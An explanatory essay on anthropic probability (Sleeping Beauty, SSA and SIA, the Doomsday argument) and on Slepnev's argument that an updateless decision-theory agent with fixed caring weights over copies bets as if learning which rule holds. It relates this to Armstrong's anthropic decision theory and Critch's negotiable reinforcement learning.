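# Vladimir Slepnev's argument that updateless agents can learn anthropic probabilities

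## Two rules for anthropic probability, and a decision theory that uses neither

An anthropic probability is the probability a person assigns to a state of the world, or to being a particular observer in it, when the number of observers or copies depends on that state. Philosophers have two main rules for calculating these probabilities, and the rules give different answers. In June 2018 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, posted *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that an agent that starts from neither rule, and whose preferences never change, can end up betting as if it were learning which rule is true.

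### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced philosophers to the usual test case. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

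One answer is 1/2. The coin is fair, and she learns nothing from waking because she knew she would wake. The other answer is 1/3. In 600 runs of the experiment, we expect 300 heads and 300 tails, which gives 300 wakings after heads and 600 after tails. A third of all wakings follow heads, and she can't tell which waking this one is.

Elga defends 1/3 without appealing to repeated runs of the experiment. Beauty could be in any of three predicaments: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Suppose someone tells her the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday feel identical to her, so she should split her confidence evenly between them. Now suppose someone tells her instead that it is Monday. The researchers can toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they need the result only on Monday night. She would then be predicting a future toss of a fair coin, so her confidence in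 heads should be 1/2. All three predicaments are therefore equally likely, and each gets 1/3.

Someone who answers 1/2 has to reject a step in the argument for 1/3. If heads gets 1/2 and the two tails-wakings get 1/4 each, then on hearing that it is Monday, Beauty should raise her confidence in heads to 2/3, which is awkward because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. The answer 1/3 has an awkward consequence too, which Elga accepts. On Sunday Beauty's confidence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday, even though she expects to learn nothing in between that rules out any possible world.

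*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, makes the missing information visible by adding a clock to the wall and having each waking happen at a random time between eight and nine. Beauty now learns that she was awake at, say, 8:17 and some seconds on at least one day of the experiment. This is twice as likely with two wakings as with one, so the odds shift to 2:1 for tails. AlephNeil conceded in the comments that a different procedure, picking a coin result first and then one of its wakings at random, brings back 1/2.

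### SSA and SIA

The two answers generalise into two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who exist in your world, and a world gains no probability from having more observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply each world's probability by the number of observers in it who could be you.

Neal (2006) gives formulas for both rules in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. In a given world, D is the number of observers whose evidence matches yours, and C is the number in the "reference class", the group you treat yourself as a random member of. You multiply the world's prior probability by D/C under SSA, or by D under SIA, then rescale so that the probabilities of all the worlds add up to one.

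If Beauty's wakings count as the observers, D and C are both 1 on heads and both 2 on tails. SSA multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1, so heads stays at 1/2. SIA multiplies the probability of tails by 2, which lowers heads to 1/3 after normalization.

Nothing in the problem determines the C in the first formula, yet SSA's answer depends on it. If the reference class also includes a thousand other waking moments from Beauty's life, her share of it becomes 1/1001 on heads and 2/1002 on tails, and SSA gives almost exactly 1/3. SSA gives 1/2 only if the class contains the wakings in the experiment and very little else. Under SIA, C drops out as long as the class includes everyone who might have had your evidence.

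### What each rule buys, and at what price

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named both rules, argues for SSA in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Some cosmological theories describe a universe so large that every possible observation happens somewhere, if only to a brain formed by random heat fluctuations. Astronomers measure the background radiation of the sky at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If the true figure were 3.1, a few deluded observers in a big enough universe would still read 2.7, so the fact that somebody read 2.7 is no evidence against 3.1. The evidence has to be that *we* read 2.7. To work out how probable that is, you need to treat yourself as a random observer and know what fraction of observers would get such a reading.

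Bostrom finds the same step in a debate in physics. In 1895 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that the orderly region around us is a chance fluctuation in a universe that is otherwise in thermal equilibrium. Critics replied that small pockets of order that could still hold observers would be vastly more common than a region as big as ours. That objection is good only if we should expect to be where most observers are.

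This is a strong argument for having some sampling rule, but a weaker one for choosing SSA over SIA, since, as Neal points out, adding SIA handles the deluded observers just as well. The advantage of SSA is that it doesn't lead people to conclude, without empirical evidence, that the universe must contain many observers.

The best-known problem with SSA is that it leads to the Doomsday argument. According to Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument, and Richard Gott and John Leslie developed it. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. A random human has a one in 200 billion chance of holding that place in the birth order if humanity dies out after 200 billion people, and a one in 200 trillion chance if 200 trillion people live. Your birth rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if humanity dies out early. Someone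 who began with 1% confidence in early extinction, based on ordinary evidence about asteroids and wars, should raise it to about 91%.

Hardly anyone likes the doomsday argument, but there is no agreement on where it goes wrong. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom reports having met over a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another. Neal objects to the reference class, asking why we should count humans rather than all intelligent beings or all primates. Bostrom compares this choice to the choice of a prior, which many statisticians are comfortable making. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

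The argument fails under SIA. Exactly one person in each future is the 60 billionth human, so D is 1 in both and the probability stays at 1%.

SIA's drawback appears in Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. Before anyone runs an experiment, a philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. When physicists then run an experiment and the result counts against the first theory, the philosopher dismisses it because the chance of fraud or a broken instrument is surely greater than one in a trillion.

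Katja Grace argues in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* that answering 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty is virtually the same position as the Presumptuous Philosopher's, so one can't keep the first and reject the second. If tails led to a million wakings instead of two, SIA would make Beauty nearly certain of tails when she woke, and would return her to 1/2 if she learned that this was the first waking. SSA would start her at 1/2 and make her nearly certain of heads once she learned that it was the first. Since both rules produce extreme confidence, though at different moments, the Presumptuous Philosopher is a real problem for SIA but a poor reason to switch to SSA.

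The people who disagree about these rules still agree that there is a correct answer. Elga calls 1/3 "the correct answer". Bostrom treats SSA, or something very like it, as a necessary part of scientific method. Neal rejects both rules as ad hoc and proposes conditioning on the existence of someone with your entire set of memories, which usually gives the same numbers as SIA. But he still considers a probability to be a degree of belief that follows from correct principles of reasoning, and he finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. On all of these views, there is a credence Beauty ought to hold, regardless of her preferences or the bets she is offered.

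### Choosing a policy instead

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked what a decision algorithm should output for each input it might receive, when the same algorithm may be running in several programs or in several places in one world. In UDT, the agent gives each possible world a fixed weight, then looks for the best policy, meaning a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent could make.

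*SUDT*, a stripped-down formal version that Benja Fallenstein posted in 2014, reduces this to one line of mathematics. For each possible world w there is a weight P(w), and for each world and policy π there is an outcome with some utility U(w, π). The agent follows the policy that maximises

Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

with the sum running over all the worlds the agent started with, including those that its observations have since excluded.

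Wei Dai's first example of why an agent would keep excluded worlds in the sum is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. A UDT agent scores each policy over both worlds. Paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing, so the UDT agent pays.

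That may make the agent seem unable to learn from evidence. In a comment on Slepnev's introduction to the theory, *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Vaniver objected that if UDT really is updateless, it ignores evidence, and that a decision theory that ignores evidence is worthless.

An updateless agent still takes evidence into account, as a small example shows. Someone picks one of two coins, each with weight 0.5. The first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. You watch one toss and can then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is the first one. What is the most you should pay after seeing heads?

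An updateless agent treats "buy the ticket if I saw heads" as one line of a policy, which it judges before the toss. That line takes effect with weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first coin and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second. At a price of p dollars, the line is worth 0.45 × (1 − p) − 0.05 × p = 0.45 − 0.5p, which is positive for any price under 90 cents. The best policy therefore bets on the first coin at 9:1 after heads. Bayes' rule gives the same odds, but this agent has not revised the weight of 0.5 it gives each coin. After two heads in a row, the figures would be 0.405 and 0.005, and the odds 81:1.

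What you would do after tails doesn't affect which choice is best after heads, because it adds the same amount to the total for every choice. Slepnev's introduction explains the theory's treatment of evidence in the same way. The observation determines which worlds an action can affect, and in what proportion. Revising the weights as well would count the observation twice.

Wei Dai works through a longer case, an urn of five red and five white balls, in which the agent must state the chance of red before each draw. The best policy is again to give the textbook answer, the share of red balls among those left, so the stated chance falls from 1/2 to 4/9 if the first ball is red.

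The agreement with Bayes fails in counterfactual mugging, because the predictor's payment on tails depends on what you would do on heads, so the other branch is no longer a constant. It can also fail when an agent forgets. Slepnev observes in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that ordinary expected-utility reasoning is basically UDT restricted to a single player with perfect recall. Sleeping Beauty lacks perfect recall, and a person who has been copied is no longer a single player in any ordinary sense.

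Suppose a fair coin lands tails, a machine makes a second copy of you, and each copy gets a dollar. P(w) for the tails world is 0.5, but U(w, π) depends on how you value the copies. Two people each gaining a dollar could be twice as good as one person gaining a dollar, or exactly as good, or only the original body's gain could count. The weights on worlds and the rule for choosing a policy don't determine which is right. Whoever sets up the problem has to supply a caring weight for each possible copy, a fixed share of concern for that copy's welfare.

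Replying "I just care about myself" doesn't help either, because the agent is choosing a policy for everyone it may turn into, and before the copying there is no fact about which of them is "myself". In the discussion under *SUDT*, Wei Dai noted how far this is from ordinary selfishness, since each copy of a selfish human will favour itself, whereas both copies of a UDT agent will agree on how much copy one matters relative to copy two.

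Once the caring weights are set, the agent can calculate the best policy, much as in the anthropic decision theory of Armstrong (2011). It never needs the probability that it is one copy rather than another, which is what SSA and SIA are meant to supply.

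## The view that anthropic probabilities are preferences

In 2009 Wei Dai claimed that UDT converts questions about anthropic probability into questions of ethics. The weights on possible worlds stay fixed, so the number of copies can affect how an agent should bet only through what the agent values. Two people who bet differently in Sleeping Beauty might agree about every fact and differ only in how they count copies.

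### The Presumptuous Philosopher as an ethical problem

Dai's example was the Presumptuous Philosopher, who relies on SIA instead of an experiment to choose between two cosmological theories. In Dai's version, the smaller universe holds a trillion trillion observers and the larger holds a trillion times as many. To turn this into a decision, he supposed that the experiment costs one dollar. If people skip it and wrongly assume the larger universe, they will build a power plant based on false physics, and it will blow up and kill someone.

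A UDT agent gives each theory a weight of 0.5 and doesn't update it. But its decision procedure runs about a trillion times more often in the larger universe, so its choice has about a trillion times as many effects there. Skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person who dies as a result. An agent that adds up gains and losses and values a life at $10 million should skip it.

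That agent acts like the Presumptuous Philosopher, but without becoming confident that the universe is large. It has decided that many small benefits outweigh one death. Dai compared this to a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, about whether torturing one person is worse than giving a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Someone who thinks that no number of saved dollars makes up for a death can run the experiment without taking a view on SIA.

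Dai later gave a simpler version, in which everyone in either universe can accept a bet that wins $1 if their universe is the larger one and loses $1 if it is the smaller. Accepting in effect moves money from people in the small universe to people in the large one. If you care about total welfare, you should accept, since there are far more winners than losers. If you care about average welfare, you should be indifferent, because the average falls by a dollar in one universe and rises by the same amount in the other. Most people have some sympathy with both views, and Dai suggested that this is why SIA seems obvious in some thought experiments and absurd in others.

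Dai was less sure what to do about it. People could change their ethics to fit their views on probability, or the reverse, depending on which they held more firmly. Or they could decide that the two subjects shouldn't be so entangled and that the whole approach is a mistake. Dai had tried both adjustments without settling on either.

### Pricing a bet without a probability

Armstrong (2017) states the preference view most fully in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a technical report that grew out of his LessWrong posts. His forum post announcing it, *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, describes ADT as basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems, with fewer and more natural assumptions.

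Armstrong first argues that the usual ways of checking a probability fail here. Long-run frequencies don't help, since Beauty's record depends on whether you count the wakings or the runs of the experiment in which she was right. Betting doesn't help much either. Suppose the researchers offer Beauty a coupon at every waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she accepts SIA and considers only what her own purchase causes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and will pay up to £2/3.

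Now suppose she accepts SSA, so that tails gets 1/2, but reasons that if she buys now she also buys at her other waking. At a price of x pounds she expects

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below £2/3. She has a different probability and a different decision theory, and she buys at exactly the same prices. An observer who saw only her purchases couldn't work out which rule she accepts.

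Armstrong therefore starts from premises both camps accept: the coin is fair, the copies are identical, and Beauty has some set of preferences. He lets her choose on Sunday, before she can be unsure which waking she is in. His main principle is that she can commit her later selves to a plan if they share her preferences and remember the commitment.

If she adds up her copies' gains, buying brings 2(1 − x) on tails and −x on heads. Weighting each by one half gives 1 − 3x/2 again, so she wants her later selves to pay up to £2/3. If she averages their gains, buying brings 1 − x on tails and −x on heads, for an expected value of ½ − x, so she wants them to pay up to £1/2. These prices match the probabilities that SIA and SSA respectively assign to tails, and she reaches them without asking how likely it is that today is Monday.

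The correspondence extends to SSA's awkward dependence on a reference class. Suppose Beauty averages welfare over her copies and 1,000 other people. The population is then 1,002 on tails and 1,001 on heads, and her top price becomes 2002/3004, or just under £2/3. SSA assigns exactly that probability to tails when the reference class contains 1,000 extra waking moments. Armstrong points out that the choice of reference class, which is puzzling as a question about evidence, closely resembles the old difficulty that people who want to maximise average welfare make different decisions depending on whose welfare they include.

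### Selfish agents

Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty can arrive at either price, depending on what she takes herself to be, even though she doesn't care about her copies and so doesn't need to decide how to count them.

He uses a variant in which nobody exists before the coin toss. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Beauty identifies herself with a particular body, she doesn't care what happens in a heads world that contains only Snow White. If she identifies herself with a particular psychology, she counts the one person in a heads world as herself, whichever body that person has, but on tails she still cares only about her own winnings. The table shows how much Beauty values a policy of buying at price x.

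| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty exists (weight 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (weight 1/4) | Tails, both exist (weight 1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gains of all copies | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Average gains of all copies | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, as a body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, as a psychology | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

Armstrong's results for selfish agents are less secure than his others. Selfish copies want different things, so Beauty can't simply commit them to a decision in advance. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that agents should decide the same way in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal decision theorist, who counts only the effects of her own act, could object to this principle.

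Armstrong also isn't consistent about selfishness. When he returns to the Presumptuous Philosopher near the end of the paper, he has a selfish philosopher bet at even odds on the two universes, without mentioning bodies or psychologies. Those odds follow only if the philosopher identifies with a psychology. Armstrong himself thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because an agent able to rewrite its definition of "me" would have reasons to do so.

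### What the view explains

The Doomsday argument looks different on this approach, because an agent can appear to bet on doom without considering extinction more likely than anyone else does. Suppose humanity will reach a total of either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, with a probability of one half for each. An agent that wants to maximise average welfare can choose a coupon that pays £1 if humanity reaches the larger number, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The coupons are equally likely to pay, but a pound raises the average a thousand times more in the small population, and only the coin coupon can pay out there. By Armstrong's formula, the coin coupon is worth about 500 times as much to this agent, so the agent chooses it.

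ADT also works in some cases where both SSA and SIA fail. If there are infinitely many observers, for example, an agent with bounded utilities can still compare policies.

These arguments give good reason to think that agents can make decisions without anthropic probabilities, but weaker reason to think that no such probabilities exist. Beauty's bets don't reveal her credence because they also depend on her values, but a believer in SIA can accept this and still hold that one credence is correct.

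Armstrong had heard a version of this reply. People often told him that ADT was interesting, but that they still wanted to know what we should really expect to see when we look at the stars with telescopes. He answered in June 2018 with *Anthropics and Fermi*, which addresses the probability that there are aliens in our galaxy.

He used proper scoring rules, which reward a stated probability so that people do best, in expectation, by giving their honest estimate. Under one such rule, Beauty states a probability q for tails at each waking and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the coin landed tails or q² if it landed heads. The best q is 2/3 if she wants to minimise the total penalty, because tails counts twice, and 1/2 if she wants to minimise the average penalty within each run of the experiment.

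Armstrong drew the same conclusion about aliens. Summing the scores of all observers leads to SIA-style estimates, averaging them leads to SSA-style estimates, and "neither is better than the other". So even a person who cares only about accuracy and not money has to decide whose accuracy counts, and how. This is the best argument for the preference view, because accuracy was the obvious neutral standard for choosing between the two rules.

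### Slepnev's resistance

Slepnev had helped to develop UDT, but he doubted this part of it for years before he wrote his 2018 post. In 2011 Armstrong proposed on LessWrong that people stop asking which future copy they should expect to become, and ask instead how many chocolate bars a given copy would have to receive before they would give up one now. Slepnev commented that a utility function in UDT is strange. He had thought he had preferences about his own future, such as liking a high chance of chocolate, but UDT required him to have preferences about the whole universe, including whether an additional copy of him with slightly worse chocolate left him better off. He found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, when it mostly hid the problem.

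Dai replied that he had always been open about the theory turning anthropic problems into ethical ones. Slepnev couldn't accept that the answers were indeterminate. Someone who is copied many times in a row will remember some frequency of outcomes, and he thought there must be a fact about what that frequency would be, even if nobody yet knew whether it depended on the algorithms in our brains or the thickness of the silicon wafers in our computers.

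Dai answered with a thought experiment. In each round, a machine makes two copies of a person called A, and the three people are labelled A, B and C. Before seeing their labels, they all guess "A" or "not A". They then learn their labels, and the machine makes a further copy of each person who guessed correctly and gives that copy some cake. At the end of the round, the machine deletes everyone except the original A, who goes on to the next. After a hundred rounds, the survivor remembers being A every time. But "not A" was the better guess in every round, because it produced two cake-eating copies instead of one, so the remembered frequency of 100% would have been a bad guide to action.

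Slepnev protested that killing observers to change the frequency was cheating. If you kill everyone who sees a coin land heads, the survivors will remember tails, but they were still right to expect heads half the time. Dai then asked what would happen if you brought the deleted people back and averaged their records. The average frequency of A is still close to 100%, because someone deleted in round 100 remembers 99 rounds as A and only one as B or C. Slepnev preferred to count every occasion on which a person learned a label, which gives 1/3 for A and agrees with the better guess. He admitted that his method might also be wrong. By this point they were disagreeing about how to pool the memories of many copies, which is much the same disagreement as that between SSA and SIA.

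Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to UDT, denied that there would be a single frequency to observe, because copies with different histories will remember different frequencies, and a few will see patterns that look like secret messages. Slepnev replied that tossing a coin also splits observers, in a sense, yet people who toss coins see stable frequencies and not chaos. Nesov answered that the versions who see chaos exist too, but have so little weight in the agent's prior that they hardly matter to its decisions.

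Slepnev asked where that prior was supposed to be. If it was only a feature of his brain, he wanted to know which part to adjust to win the lottery. If it was something outside him, it looked like a hidden fact about which experiences are more real, which the preference view was meant to avoid. Nesov tried to define reality as whatever one ought to expect, but Slepnev couldn't see how this differed from believing in the hidden fact.

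Slepnev returned to the subject in June 2018, in the comments on *Anthropics and Fermi*. He described someone who assumes that a penny favours heads by 99 to 1 and spends a day offering people bets on that basis. That person will lose money, and the penny will still land heads about half the time. Slepnev argued that the odds people act on are distinct from the frequency they observe, and he thought Armstrong had explained only the odds. Armstrong replied that an agent whose prior allowed for other biases would learn from the tosses and move towards even odds. He added that when an agent has copies, the expectation of an event is no longer well defined, but decision theory still works.

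Slepnev then said that most human values seem to be about which conscious experiences happen, and in what proportions. Armstrong replied that this led back to the same choice of whether two identical copies having the same experience count as two, one, or something in between.

This time Slepnev accepted Armstrong's framing of the question. He said that if he remembered being copied many times, and the frequencies he remembered matched SIA to the tenth decimal place, he would probably value his copies according to SIA, and likewise for SSA. Until then he was "a value-learning agent", willing to adopt either rule depending on what he experienced. He asked how he should choose his values if Armstrong wanted him to fix them now.

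Slepnev's reply concedes less than it seems to, because although he now speaks of valuing copies, as Dai and Armstrong do, he still wants experience to determine how to value them. An updateless agent's preferences are fixed from the start, so it would seem unable to learn this from experience. Slepnev expanded the comment into *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* to show how it could.

Dai became less confident in the preference view. In 2023 he posted *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a list of problems that were unsolved when he mostly stopped working on the subject. One is that humans seem to have values that refer to "me" and "now", which UDT assumes its agents lack. Another concerns his 2009 claim that, under UDT, different approaches to anthropic reasoning are different preferences. He was no longer sure that this was right, and if it was, he asked, "where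 are these preferences supposed to come from?"

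## Slepnev's copying game and what the agent does in it

Sleeping Beauty forgets each waking, so she never accumulates evidence for or against a rule such as SSA or SIA. Slepnev wanted a game in which the two rules recommend opposite bets and the players remember the result of every round, and he described one in *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*.

### The game

Tomorrow an event may happen, at odds of 1:N. If it happens, there will be N² copies of you, and otherwise there will be only one. Today you choose between two bets. One pays a dollar to each copy if the event happens, and the other pays you a dollar if it doesn't.

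If N = 10, the event has a chance of 1/11 and leaves 100 copies. Under SSA, your chance of ending up in the copying world is 1/11. Under SIA, each world is also weighted by the number of people in it, which gives 1/11 × 100 for copying and 10/11 × 1 for no copying. The odds are 10:1 in favour of copying, so your chance is 10/11.

For any N, the chance of having been copied is 1/(N+1) under SSA and N/(N+1) under SIA. Copying is N times less likely than not copying but leaves N² times as many people, so counting people reverses the odds from 1:N to N:1. Someone who accepts SSA should therefore bet against having been copied, and someone who accepts SIA should bet on it.

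The SSA figure depends on a reference class that contains only you and your copies. If the class also included 1,000 other people, SSA would favour copying at about 9:1, and the two rules would be hard to tell apart in the game.

Everyone who exists at the end of a round plays the next one and remembers all the earlier results. If the event happens five times running with N = 10, there are ten billion players. If you are one of them and began the game sure of SSA, you would have given this run a 1 in 161,051 chance, while SIA would have given it about 62%. Slepnev compares this to watching a coin land heads again and again, and says that sooner or later you would be tempted to update in favour of SIA. In his post, he tries to justify that temptation for an agent that never updates.

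A Sleeping Beauty experiment can imitate only one round of the copying game. A commenter on the post suggested a version that people could run today, with a coin weighted 10:1 and 100 times as many wakings on one side as on the other. A participant would get a 10:1 update towards one of the rules, but would lose it when the experiment ended.

### A hidden coin instead of copies

Slepnev first describes an equivalent game without copying. Before the first round, someone tosses a fair coin and records the result without showing the player. The coin decides whether the whole game follows SSA or SIA. There is a single player, and in each round a random number generator determines whether the player "gets copied". With N = 10, the chance in every round is 1/11 under SSA and 10/11 under SIA.

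This is an ordinary problem about a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the player's history contains c results of "copied" and u results of "not copied". Each "copied" is N times as likely under SIA as under SSA, and each "not copied" is N times as likely under SSA. The coin was fair, so the odds for SIA over SSA are now

N^(c−u) : 1.

Only the difference between the two counts matters. After five "copied" and three "not copied" with N = 10, the odds are 100:1 for SIA. The chance of "copied" in the next round is then

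100/101 × 10/11 + 1/101 × 1/11 = 1001/1111,

or about 90%. The player makes the most money by betting on whichever result has come up more often so far. UDT recommends the same bets, since it agrees with Bayes' rule in problems of this ordinary sort.

### The same bets with fixed weights

The copying game has no hidden coin. The copies all exist, and nothing in the set-up makes one rule true. To describe what an updateless agent does in this game, Slepnev links to a version of UDT that he set out in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014).

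That model treats a decision problem as a tree. Some branch points are chance events, with a probability for each branch, and others are the player's choices. The model groups choice points that the player can't tell apart, and the player must use the same strategy at every point in a group. Each path through the tree ends in a utility, and the solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility. If several people are involved, the model treats their choices as successive choices by a single player. Finding the solution doesn't require the probability that the player is at one point in a group rather than another, so the model needs no anthropic probabilities.

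Slepnev adds a rule that gives each copy alive at the end of the copying game a caring weight equal to the average of its SSA and SIA probabilities. These weights already account for how likely each event was, so no randomness remains. The agent faces one fixed tree of copies and wants to maximise their total winnings, with each copy's winnings multiplied by its weight.

Slepnev explained this way of thinking in July 2018 in the comments on *Complete Class* (2018), a post by abramdemski about the foundations of decision theory. He wrote that the version of UDT he was using has no probabilities, only a utility function over "combined outcomes", each of which specifies what happens in every possible world at once. In the copying game, probabilities are used only to construct such a utility function.

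The table gives the sums for two rounds with N = 10. All the copies with a given history share its weight equally.

| History | Copies with this history, if it occurs | SSA probability | SIA probability | Caring weight (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, copied | 10,000 | 1/121 | 100/121 | 101/242 |
| Copied, not copied | 100 | 10/121 | 10/121 | 10/121 |
| Not copied, copied | 100 | 10/121 | 10/121 | 10/121 |
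| Not copied, not copied | 1 | 100/121 | 1/121 | 101/242 |

Before the first round, the agent is indifferent because the two histories that begin with "copied" have a total weight of 101/242 + 20/242 = 1/2, and so do the two that begin with "not copied".

A player who remembers "copied" from the first round and has to bet on the second can't affect anyone in the bottom two rows. A bet on copying pays people with a total weight of 101/242, and a bet against it pays people with a total of 20/242, so the player bets on copying at odds of 101:20. The player of the hidden-coin game would accept the same odds after one "copied", since 10/11 × 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/11 = 101/121.

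A player who remembers "not copied" bets against copying, at the same odds. If every player follows this policy, the second round is worth 202/242 of a dollar to the agent, or about 83 cents. Always betting on copying, or always betting against it, is worth 50 cents.

The same thing happens however long the game lasts. Let S be the total SSA probability of everyone who shares your history, and let I be their total SIA probability. The caring weight of the descendants who would gain from a bet on copying is

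½ × [S × 1/(N+1) + I × N/(N+1)],

and the weight of those who would gain from a bet against it is

½ × [S × N/(N+1) + I × 1/(N+1)].

The first total is larger whenever I is larger than S, and I/S is N^(c−u). So you should bet on copying if your history contains more rounds with copying than without, just as in the hidden-coin game. Later rounds don't change this, because they divide a branch's weight among more people without changing the total.

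Slepnev found the result surprising, because one would expect an agent that values its copies by a half-and-half mixture of SSA and SIA to keep betting on that mixture, whatever it saw. Each player still values its descendants by the same mixture, but a player with a history full of copying knows that its next bet will mostly affect people with a high SIA weight and a low SSA weight. UDT treats ordinary evidence the same way.

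In the copying game, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a separate action for each history, so players who existed side by side and began as the same person can bet against each other. Slepnev had stressed UDT's choice of a complete policy in the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, using a game in which two people in separate rooms each hear which button to press. They win $500 if both obey and $100 if only one does. The payoff from obeying "press button 1" therefore depends on what someone who hears a different instruction will do.

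### Shared and separate events

Slepnev's post doesn't specify whether the many players who exist after the first copying share a single event in the next round or each have their own. The calculation above is correct if they share one. It is also correct if each player has a separate event, provided that SSA is applied round by round, so that players consider only what will become of themselves next. Slepnev's hidden-coin game works that way, with the random number generator choosing which copy the player becomes after each round.

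But you can also read SSA as a rule for treating yourself as a random draw from everyone alive when the game ends. This reading gives different numbers when the events are separate.

Suppose the first round left 100 of you, and each then has an independent 1/11 chance of being copied again. About nine will be copied, making about 900 people, and about 91 will stay single. Roughly 10/11 of the final population will therefore remember "copied" from the second round as well. SSA and SIA now both give a probability of about 10/11 to being copied again.

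A player who remembers one copying would still bet on a second, at about 10:1, but would learn nothing more about the two rules from the result. The odds for SIA over SSA would stay near 10:1, whereas by Slepnev's formula they should rise to 100:1 after a second copying or return to even after none. Someone who has never been copied is still alone and can get evidence from the next round, but after the first copying, later rounds provide no more evidence. The long histories in Slepnev's examples count in full only if the players share their events or SSA applies one round at a time.

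### Two parties and one machine

Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and UC Berkeley, had published a closely related theorem a year earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch considers two parties with different goals and beliefs about the world who build a machine to act for them both. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own beliefs, without being worse for the other.

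Critch shows that every such policy maximises a weighted sum

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂],

where each party's utility is averaged using that party's own beliefs. The parties settle the weights w₁ and w₂ before the machine starts. Once the machine has made some observations, however, its best action is the one that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂],

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the parties' beliefs gave to those observations, given the machine's actions, and the averages now take the observations into account. The machine gives more priority to the goals of whichever party predicted better.

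The proof uses a hidden coin much like Slepnev's. In an imaginary problem, a weighted coin decides at the start whether the machine will operate in the world as the first party describes it, with the first party's goals, or in the world as the second party describes it, with the second party's goals. The machine never sees the coin. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the two parties exactly when it is optimal for this problem under some weighting of the coin. The machine can then use ordinary Bayesian reasoning about how the coin landed, and as it grows more confident in one side, it gives that party more priority.

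*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer that policy in advance, although one of them will get nothing. A robot that weighted their interests equally after seeing the cake would split it, so each would expect less in advance.

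The parties are in effect betting against each other. As abramdemski puts it, they bet votes rather than money, so a party that keeps predicting badly loses influence over what the machine does.

This becomes Slepnev's game if one party believes SSA, the other believes SIA, and they start with equal weights. Each party wants money for the person it expects the player to become. Every "copied" multiplies the ratio of the SIA party's influence to the SSA party's by N, and every "not copied" divides it by N, so the ratio is again N^(c−u). Slepnev's agent behaves like a machine that both parties would be willing to share.

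The theorem applies directly to the hidden-coin game but not to the game with copies. Critch and Russell assume a machine with a full memory, which Slepnev's players have. But Critch also assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its surroundings, and warns that this assumption is unsuitable for a machine that someone may copy or simulate. Slepnev's caring weights extend the result to the game with copies. They give each history the same total weight as the hidden-coin game does, and each copy's winnings count separately, so a policy has the same value in both games.

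In the discussion under *Complete Class*, Slepnev mentioned a recent result of his about value learning in UDT. He was answering a worry about an agent that is unsure which of several sets of values is right. If one set includes strong preferences even about worlds where that set is wrong, it could influence the agent everywhere, whatever the evidence. Slepnev said that his result didn't have this problem. In the copying game, SSA and SIA each divide one unit of concern among the final copies. If either rule assigned more concern to the histories that are unlikely under it, less would be left for the likely ones.

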